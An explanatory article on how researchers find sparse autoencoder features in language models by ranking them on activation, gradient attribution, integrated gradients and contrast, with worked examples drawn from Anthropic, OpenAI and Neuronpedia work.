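# Finding sparse autoencoder features with prompts: ranking by activation, attribution and contrast

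## What sparse autoencoder features are and why they have to be searched for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few *features*, each drawn from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a landmark or a bug in code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to look for internal traces of concerning behaviour, such as deception.

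Dictionaries contain from about sixteen thousand to tens of millions of features, too many for anyone to read through. Researchers therefore often start by running a chosen passage through the language model, recording which features activate, and ranking them by some measure of importance.

### From text to features

Software first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total of the layers' contributions the *residual stream*. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, it has 4,096 entries for each token at every layer.

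Single entries of the vector rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) break this hypothesis into its assumptions: the activity is a combination of independent features, a feature's direction marks the concept and its length the concept's strength, only a few features are present at once, and features outnumber the vector's dimensions. They also cite counterexamples, and treat the hypothesis more as a useful framework than as an established fact.

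If it holds even roughly, a second network can learn the directions from examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes the residual-stream vector **x** of one token and computes a number for every feature *i*:

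$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The weights **w** and the bias *b* come from training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The number that comes out is the feature's *activation*. A feature *fires* on a token when its activation there is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

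$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Here *F* is the size of the dictionary, **b** is a constant vector that training also sets, and **d**ᵢ is the *decoder direction* of feature *i*, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activity when it fires. Training pushes down the sum of two terms, the error of the reconstruction and a penalty on activations:

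$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The penalty, whose weight is λ, drives most activations to zero on most tokens, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues report a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its direction. Ranking features by strength requires this convention, or the equivalent one of fixing every direction at length one, because otherwise the activations of two features are not on the same scale.

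Later dictionaries mostly use other rules to decide which features fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest activations on each token, a rule called TopK. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions and no biases. For the vector (3, 4), the encoder computes activations of 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, only the third feature fires, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original vector.

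Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. The choice of rule affects search because TopK can set a feature to zero merely because others were stronger on the same token. Its absence from a list of active features is therefore weak evidence that the concept was absent. He, Shu and colleagues trained their SAEs with TopK and then converted them to use a threshold, partly to avoid this problem.

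Researchers never give the SAE a list of concepts, and the training objective doesn't require a feature to mean anything. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) therefore distinguishes a feature, which is any unit of the trained SAE, from an interpretable feature, whose values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Some features follow a concept closely. Templeton and colleagues found one whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in images, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. Its weaker activations spread to other bridges and tourist sights. They also compared features with the model's own neurons and found that, for 82% of the features they sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

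### The size of the haystack

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary.

The largest dictionary has 33,554,432 features, so a prompt of 20 tokens gives about 671 million pairs of feature and token. Sparsity makes the activation zero for nearly all of them, but at 300 active features per token, up to 6,000 pairs remain. The number of different features is usually lower, since one feature can fire on several tokens. Examining each pair for a minute would take 100 hours. About 65% of the features in the dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, but spending a minute on each of the remaining 12 million or so would still take about 23 years without a break.

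A smaller dictionary would be easier to search, but its features are less specific. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their million-feature dictionary, which corresponded to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Rare concepts get their own features only when the dictionary is big enough. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of roughly a billion live features.

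Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding features for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues measured how much a 16-million-feature SAE trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 misses by replacing the activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean that the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept the model has.

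### Dictionaries open to anyone

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot run their own prompts through it and its dictionaries. They work instead with open models, for which several groups have published complete sets of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers its Gemma 3 models, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Llama Scope* covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

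| Suite | Released | Language models | Features per SAE | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | all; the million-feature size at four layers per model |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | all |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 or 128,000 | all |

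These dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's, but there is one for every layer. Qwen-Scope keeps 50 or 100 features per token at each layer. At the lower setting, the 20-token prompt yields 36,000 pairs across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

Researchers are still releasing new suites of SAEs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and in June 2026 they promised the weights within months. David Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* include a dictionary of 131,000 features for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. However, the DeepMind team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

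Searching for features does not require programming. Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts most of these dictionaries, lets a visitor enter a text, runs it through the model and returns the features that match best. The site indexes about 50 million features and other vectors, though this kind of search does not work for every dictionary.

### Labels

A ranking returns feature numbers, such as 31164353, that readers can't interpret without labels. Language models write most of these labels. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain single neurons in 2023, and that other groups then applied the method to SAE features. A program collects the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and a language model summarises what they have in common in a phrase. To test this label, a model given only the label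 and new text predicts where the feature will fire, and the program compares the prediction with the real activations. Templeton and colleagues compare such a label to a variable name in a program, and found that labels made all their search methods more effective.

A label can be wrong in ways that this test misses. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scores highly because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but it also covers many in which the feature doesn't. The passages behind a label also show only what activates the feature, which may differ from its effect on the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) moderately amplified a feature in a small Qwen model that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top passages.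 The model dropped the disclaimers and wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these samples were fully coherent. It seems safest to treat a label as a guess about the strongest activations.

Researchers can also look for features without a prompt, by searching feature labels or by listing the features whose decoder directions are closest to a known feature's.

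### What a ranking measures

All prompt-driven searches involve a feature's *density*, the share of tokens in general text on which it fires. If 100 of the 16,000 features in a dictionary fire on each token, the average density is about 0.6%. Some features fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers disagree about whether these dense features are errors of training. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty to their training objective for features that fire too often.

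*Aggregation* is the rule that turns a feature's activations on many tokens into one number, and the choice of rule alone can change how features rank. Suppose one feature fires at strength 8 on a single token of a 20-token prompt, and another fires at strength 2 on every token. The first feature ranks higher by maximum (8 against 2) but lower by mean (0.4 against 2), by sum, or by number of active tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the maximum in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* so that long texts and repeated words do not inflate the score. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen average over all the tokens of the model's answer, which suits their study of a tone that runs through a whole reply.

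Other measures concern the output. A *logit* is the raw score the model gives a candidate next token before converting the scores into probabilities. A *gradient* is the rate at which such a score would change if each entry of the residual stream changed slightly. *Ablation* means switching a feature off, or setting it to its average, and measuring how the output changes. It tests a feature's effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for every pair of feature and token, up to 6,000 runs for the short prompt above. *Attribution* estimates the same effects for all pairs from one gradient computation.

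*Steering* works in the opposite direction, by putting a feature in. In the usual form, which the Qwen Team also gives, a researcher adds a multiple α of the decoder direction **d** to the model's activity **h** while it writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Templeton and colleagues used a close variant, holding a feature's activation at a fixed value. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge in its replies.

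Researchers can use these measures to rank features by how strongly they fire on a text, how much they mattered for a particular output, or how much they differ between sets of texts. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock. Sorting by activation brings up features for locks and tools, but also features for the grammar of the request and the formatting of the chat. Sorting by attribution or ablation brings up the features that mattered for the word "Sorry" at the start of the reply. A feature for locks may rank lower on this list if the model would have refused a request about explosives in the same way. To find what differs, a researcher needs a second set of texts, such as requests that the chatbot answers, and sorts features by the gap between the two sets. This removes the grammar and formatting that both sets share, but it also brings up features for anything else that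 separates them, including the word "Sorry".

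## Ranking features by how strongly they fire on a chosen text

The simplest way to search a dictionary is to write a short text about the concept, pick a token, and read the labels of the features that activate most strongly there. This takes one run of the model. It is a natural first step when nobody yet knows how the model represents the concept, because the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which texts to compare, as in ranking by contrast, or which output to explain, as in ranking by attribution.

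Strength also matters mathematically. When decoder directions have length one, deleting a feature moves the rebuilt vector by a distance equal to the feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That can fail for a particular output, since later layers may depend more on a weak feature than on a strong one.

### The features on "Bridge"

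Templeton and colleagues describe targeted prompts as their main strategy for finding features, and in some cases they used only one. Their example is the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". These are the five features from their largest dictionary with the highest activations on the token "Bridge":

| Rank | Feature | What it fires on | Word or landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31164353 | the Golden Gate Bridge | landmark |
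| 2 | 17589304 | the word "bridge" in several languages | word |
| 3 | 26596740 | words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" | word |
| 4 | 21213725 | the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages | word |
| 5 | 27724527 | names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | landmark |

Only two of the five features concern the landmark, and one of those covers landmarks in general. The other three concern the wording. Still, the feature a researcher would most want ranks first, and finding it among the dictionary's 34 million features took a four-word prompt and a glance at five labels.

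This is an easy case, because the bridge is famous and the prompt contains its full name. On this prompt alone, a feature for the bridge and a feature for the English phrase would look the same. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the top feature depended on the English words by taking the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Korean, Russian and Greek, and removing any English in parentheses. The feature had the highest average activation on every sentence they show. English spelling can't explain this, although each sentence still names the bridge.

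They also used the method on a larger scale to check which concepts their dictionaries covered. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five strongest features on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet label each one. A human rater then decided whether any label singled out the concept. A label with "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, but "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not. This search produced the 60% figure for London's boroughs. The true coverage could be somewhat higher, because the search may have missed a borough whose feature ranked below the top five or had too vague a label.

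Because each search takes so little compute, a researcher can follow up a promising feature by changing the text. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that fired on a Python function with the variable "right" mistyped as "rihgt". It fired on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. The feature also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, neither of which involves a typo. The first prompt alone would have supported at least three different labels, but after these tests they concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code.

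### Neuronpedia's two searches

Neuronpedia offers two versions of this method for open models. The older one, "Search via Inference", ranks features over a whole text by their highest activation on any single token. The user enters the text and chooses a set of SAEs, which can span all the layers of a model.

Neuronpedia demonstrates this with a sentence about Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations* and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. A visitor who cares only about the title can click on its words in the results and reload the search. The site then sorts features by the sum of their activations on the selected tokens. In the demonstration, the new top feature was one that activates on "Great". The visitor can also restrict the list to certain layers. This helps because the model's activity tends to grow in later layers, so ranking raw activations across all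 layers can favour features from later ones.

Johnny Lin, who created the site, found this search annoying for anyone interested in particular tokens, since they had to filter the results by hand. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, introduced a second search that lists the strongest features at each token. It works as follows:

1. The visitor picks a single SAE, such as one for layer 20 of a Gemma model, and enters a text.
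2. The site shows the tokens of the text, with a list of features below them. By default, it puts the features that fired on the most tokens first.
3. Hovering over a token brings up its strongest features, and hovering over a feature shows which tokens activated it.
4. Clicking on a feature opens a panel where the visitor can test it on other text or steer the model with it.

The visitor can also sort by maximum activation or by density, and hide the first token and features that fire very often. In Lin's demonstration, which uses a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. The label fits the text, but it would fit many other texts equally well. The main drawback Lin mentions is that this search handles only one SAE at a time, so a visitor who doesn't know which layer to look in has to repeat the search for different layers.

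Both searches were still available in late 2026. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists searching SAE features and testing them with one's own text among the site's uses, and the documentation for its *Inference Server*, the software that runs the models, has a separate command for each search. Programmers can also send several texts at once. In August 2026, the site moved to a faster engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that this lets the site accept longer texts and more requests. Visitors can run whole-text searches on the Qwen-Scope dictionaries through Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page, but they have to ask the team to enable them for *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, a set from the research group EleutherAI.

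### Choosing the token and the rule

A token's vector draws only on that token and earlier ones, so the vector at "Golden" is the same whether the next word is "Gate" or "retriever". The vector at "Bridge" is the first that can draw on the whole name, so the last token of a name is usually a good place to look for its features.

For some features, the best place to measure activation is later still. Templeton and colleagues found a California feature that fires most strongly on the text after the word "California". Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. In a definition, it fires at the end, once the model has read what the function does, so a search on the function's first word could miss it. Other concepts, such as a character's bluff in a story, have no particular token that stands for them, so the researcher has to combine activations from many tokens.

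The rule for combining them can then decide the result. Suppose that a 20-token text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates three features, one for the word "bridge", one for the landmark, and one for travel writing:

| Feature | Activations | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bridge" | 12 on one token | **12** | 12 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 5 on each of four tokens | 5 | **20** | **1.0** | 4 |
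| Travel writing | 1 on each of 16 tokens | 1 | 16 | 0.8 | **16** |

Ranking by maximum puts the word feature first, ranking by sum or mean puts the landmark feature first, and ranking by number of tokens puts the travel writing feature first. In general, the maximum favours features that respond sharply to one word, while counting tokens favours those that follow the topic or style of a passage. By default, Neuronpedia's whole-text search ranks by maximum and its per-token search ranks by count, so the two tools can produce quite different lists for the same text, even with the same SAE. The "historical references" feature is the sort of result to expect from counting.

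Counting also gives an activation of 0.01 the same weight as one of 10. This is less of a problem for dictionaries that use JumpReLU, because its thresholds remove the weakest activations.

Ranking features by sum or by mean gives the same order within one text, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens, which is the same for every feature. The two rankings can differ when a researcher combines texts of different lengths. Adding up activations gives long texts more weight, while averaging within each text first gives every text the same weight. The maximum tends to be higher in longer texts, since each feature has more chances to reach a high value.

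Summing a feature's activations over a few selected tokens can also mislead, which may explain the *Great Expectations* result. The sum treats both words of the title equally, although the title is complete only at the second. If a feature for the word "Great" has an activation of 10 on the first token, and a feature for the novel has an activation of 7 on the second, the feature for the word ranks higher. Selecting only "Expectations" would reverse the order. It seems sensible to try more than one ranking rule, and to distrust a feature that ranks highly under only one unless there is a reason to expect it, such as a concept that appears in a single word.

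### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Whatever the ranking rule, researchers end up reading feature labels, which usually come from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly. Within weeks of the Anthropic paper, another SAE researcher objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that this gives a false sense of security. The researcher estimated by eye from the paper's graph that the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes fewer than 10% of that feature's activations. On the median text where the feature fires, the bridge is irrelevant. The researcher compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases.

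The graph comes from a test that Templeton and colleagues ran on four features, including the one for the bridge. For each feature, they collected about 1,000 activations from the training data and asked Claude 3 Opus to score how well the proposed description matched the text, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the words on which the feature fired). They plotted the scores against activation strength. Strong activations all matched the description well, and the match worsened as activations weakened.

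Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related things, such as other landmarks in San Francisco. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strength. Some weak activations are recognizably related to the label. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure, which fires strongly on trains and tunnels, fires weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

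The test therefore supports the objection about the typical activation, but also supports using the label when the activation is strong. Suppose a feature fires 900 times at strength 0.5 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 8 on text about the bridge. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but these make up 64% of the total activation (800 of 1,250 units) and include every activation above half the maximum. A commenter on the post suggested weighting activations by strength in this way, arguing that removing weak ones damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The post's author suggested hiding everything below about half of the maximum. Neither suggestion shows that weak activations do nothing, and the commenter agreed that they matter somewhat.

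A feature's rank on a token isn't enough to tell whether its label applies. Suppose one feature has an activation of 6 on the chosen token and a maximum of 60 in general text, and another has an activation of 4 and a maximum of 5. The first ranks higher, but it is at 10% of its maximum, where labels are least reliable, while the second is at 80%. Neuronpedia shows the strongest known activations on each feature's page, so comparing an activation with the feature's maximum takes a few seconds.

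The objection is a bigger problem for monitoring than for search. Someone who searches with a text about the bridge already knows that the text mentions it. An alarm that went off whenever the code-error feature fired would be used on code not known to contain an error, and according to the post, it would produce many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them, but some real errors would be missed.

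The four features in the test are not a representative sample, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward interpretations. On the same scale, randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer, which is a weaker result. A language model assigned the scores, though the researchers checked some by hand.

The test checks whether the concept is present when a feature fires, but a search also depends on whether the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased examples of a concept. They offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

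Lin ran a larger check on a simpler concept, words that start with "z". SAEs often do badly with first letters because of *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. If a dictionary has a feature for "zebra", that feature may also carry the information that the word starts with "z", and the general feature then doesn't fire on "zebra". Lin entered several z-words into the per-token search, using an SAE trained by a method that aims to reduce such problems, and found a feature that seemed to fire on all of them. He then tested it on 427 English words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on every one. Lin cautions that this doesn't mean absorption is solved. Where it does occur, someone who searched with "zebra" alone could read every label on the list and still not find the general feature.

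## Ranking features by their contribution to an output

A feature can activate strongly on a prompt but have almost no influence on the model's output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compares feature activations with output gradients and reports that many strongly active features had little or no gradient.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked features in Google's Gemma 2 9B by how strongly each one's activity was statistically associated with the output across many prompts. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top feature barely changed that probability. Switching off the 23rd changed the model's activity only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. They chose this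 example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

They also prove that the problem is general. If two features fire together at the same strength in every text a researcher has, later layers might use only one of them, but no score based on activations and outputs alone could identify which one. The gradient can, because it is computed from the model's weights and gives the response to each direction separately. The proof covers any ablation or steering that moves the model's activity in a direction in which it doesn't vary across the observed texts.

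### From ablation to attribution

The formula for attribution starts from ablation. Let *m* be the output to explain, such as the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy", and let *f*ᵢ be the activation of feature *i* on one token. Switching the feature off there subtracts *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ from the residual stream **x**. Everything else stays in place, including the part of **x** that the SAE failed to rebuild. The effect of the feature is the resulting drop in *m*:

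$$A_i = m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

It is positive if the feature favoured "sad" and negative if it favoured "happy". If *m* changes along a nearly straight line as the feature shrinks to zero, the drop is roughly the slope times the distance. The gradient **g** of *m* contains the slope for each entry of **x**, so the slope along the feature's direction is the dot product **d**ᵢ · **g**. This gives

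$$m(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) \approx m(\mathbf{x}) - f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

and therefore

$$A_i \approx f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution. One forward pass gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives **g** at every token. Each attribution then takes one dot product and one multiplication. For the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5 from the TopK example, a gradient of (0.5, −0.25) gives a slope of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and an attribution of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

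A weakly active feature can rank above a strongly active one on this measure. A feature with an activation of 25 and a slope of 0.001 contributes 0.025 to the logit difference, while one with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.2 contributes 0.6. Since a logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, removing the second feature would divide the odds of "sad" over "happy" by about 1.8, while removing the first would divide them by about 1.03.

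Features with large negative attributions, such as the 23rd feature in the Turkey example, end up at the bottom of a list sorted by attribution, where they are easy to overlook. Sorting by absolute value puts the features that strongly opposed an answer near the top, along with those that strongly supported it.

### Sadness and Sacramento

Templeton and colleagues tried attribution on prompts that require some inference. For one of these, *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, they compared the completions "sad" and "happy". The same two features ranked highest by both attribution and ablation. One fires when someone expresses a wish to be alone, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on expressions of sadness and grief, and was active on "John feels".

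They also sorted the features by average activation over the prompt. Several of the strongest fired on the marker at the start of the model's input. Among the rest, the feature for wanting to be alone still ranked first, but the next two fired on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word "alone". Those two reflect the prompt's wording. The sadness feature is more informative because the prompt never mentions sadness, so the model had apparently begun to infer how John feels by the middle layer.

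Answering the other prompt, *Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is*, takes more steps. The answer is Sacramento, and Templeton and colleagues compared it with Albany, the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order.

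The prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state, and the features for all three rank low when sorted by activation. The Lakers feature ranked 70th, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which fires on things like the city's telephone area codes, 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

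These features could still have been related to Kobe Bryant in general rather than to the question. To check, Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting an answer that starts with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model had used them to find the state capital.

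Across all the active features in the John prompt and the first Bryant prompt, attribution correlated with ablation effect at about 0.81, while activation correlated at only 0.12. These figures come from two prompts and one model, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the top features mostly represented the words of the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

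Even with a correlation of 0.81, attribution can also be wrong for individual features, so it works best as a filter. Templeton and colleagues often used it to choose which features to ablate. For the earlier 20-token prompt, ablating only the top 100 feature-token pairs would take 100 runs instead of 6,000. However, a feature whose attribution is far too low may be filtered out before ablation.

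Guo and colleagues tested the gradient more broadly, on eleven tasks with four combinations of model and SAE from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When switching off a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's activity predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fired elsewhere. Predicting the direction of each effect is a weaker test than ranking the features correctly, but the results suggest that those from Claude 3 Sonnet weren't a fluke.

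### Choices that change the ranking

Attribution explains a particular output, so the first thing to settle is the comparison. A feature that raises two tokens equally has no effect on the difference between their logits. Here is an invented example with two features that help to produce "Sacramento", assuming that neither affects the average token:

| Feature | Adds to "Sacramento" | Adds to "Albany" | Attribution against "Albany" | Attribution against the average token |
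|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city name comes next | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | **2.0** |
| California | 1.2 | 0 | **1.2** | 1.2 |

Comparing with "Albany" shows which features made the model choose this city over another. Templeton and colleagues also allow a comparison with the average of all tokens, which includes features that made the model name a city at all. They found that some comparison tokens brought up features broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than saying something true but useless, such as that the capital of the state is the capital of the state. If so, the features contributed to the answer but don't explain how the model found it.

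For longer outputs, a researcher can replace the logit difference with the log-probability of a whole completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, do this at OpenAI with a dictionary of about two million features.

Another choice is what to compare the feature's activation with. Templeton and colleagues use zero, so their attributions estimate what would happen if the feature were absent. With a general baseline *b*ᵢ, the formula becomes

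$$A_i \approx (f_i - b_i)\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a feature's average activation over a large set of prompts as the baseline, instead of zero. This matters most for features that are nearly always on. If a feature usually has an activation of 20, has 22 on this prompt, and has a slope of 0.05, its attribution is 1.1 against zero but only 0.1 against its average. A feature that is usually silent and fires here at 4 with a slope of 0.1 gets about 0.4 either way, so it ranks below the first feature with a zero baseline but above it with an average one. An average baseline seems better for finding what was special about a prompt. Setting a feature that is almost never off to zero can also put the model in a state it doesn't normally encounter.

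The baseline can also come from a second prompt. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compare pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to explain why the model prefers "is" or "are". A feature for schools that fires equally on both gets a score of zero, which leaves the features that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. The method requires a second prompt that differs only in the relevant respect, which is hard to write for many behaviours.

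Dupre la Tour and Mossing also change the basic formula by replacing the activation with the projection of the model's whole activity onto the decoder direction, **x** · **d**ᵢ, which skips the encoder. A feature can get a score even when the SAE set it to zero. In the TopK example, the feature with direction (1, 0) had an activation of zero, but the projection of the vector (3, 4) onto that direction is 3. This avoids missing features that the SAE narrowly excluded in favor of others, but it also scores features that the SAE didn't use to describe the text.

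Some methods rank features by slope alone, without multiplying by activation. An inactive feature with a slope of 0.5 then ranks above an active one with a slope of 0.2, even though the inactive feature's attribution is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the slope alone is best for finding features that could push the model towards a completion, and so for choosing which features to steer with. Attribution is best for finding features that contributed to the completion, so they recommend computing it on text that the model wrote itself. They also take the difference in attribution between paired completions from the same prompt, and test the top features by steering.

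Attribution scores are easier to combine across tokens than activations are. If the straight-line approximation holds, the effect of removing a feature everywhere is the sum of its effects at each token. Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects within each text and then average over texts, unless every text follows the same template. In that case they keep the positions separate, so a feature on the subject of a sentence counts separately from the same feature on the verb.

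Finally, the result depends on the layer, because an SAE can only reveal what the model represents at the point where the SAE reads its activity. Templeton and colleagues suspect that when attribution found only features for the input or output, most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. They report preliminary results in which SAEs at other layers revealed intermediate steps of other computations. With an open model, a researcher can repeat the search at each layer with only a few more dot products, because a single backward pass can return the gradients for every layer.

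### When the slope misleads

Attribution uses the slope at a feature's current activation, which can be very different from the slope at lower activations. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the logit difference for each unit of activation up to 3.5, and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 10, the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero and the feature ranks level with features that have no effect. Yet switching it off would lower the logit difference by 1.75.

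*Integrated gradients* reduces this error by measuring the slope at several points between the baseline and the actual activation, and averaging. With *N* steps and a baseline of zero, the score is

$$A_i \approx f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} s_i\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\,f_i\right)$$

where *s*ᵢ(*a*) is the slope when the feature's activation is *a*. In the example, ten steps measure the slope at activations of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. It is 0.5 at the first four points and zero at the other six, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. That is close to the true effect of 1.75, and more steps would bring it closer.

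If only one feature changes, the score approaches the exact ablation effect as the number of steps grows. But doing this separately for each feature would take more computation than ablation, which is exact and needs only one run per feature. Marks and colleagues instead compute each step in parallel for all the features at one place in the model. Each feature's score is still an estimate, because the other features change at the same time, but ten steps are enough to score thousands of features.

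They compared both methods with exact effects on 30 sentences in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter research model. Plain attribution was accurate for most features, but its scores were sometimes too low, mainly in the early residual stream and in the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. Low scores may therefore be less of a problem for the middle-layer dictionaries that researchers usually search, though results from a model this small are weak evidence about large ones.

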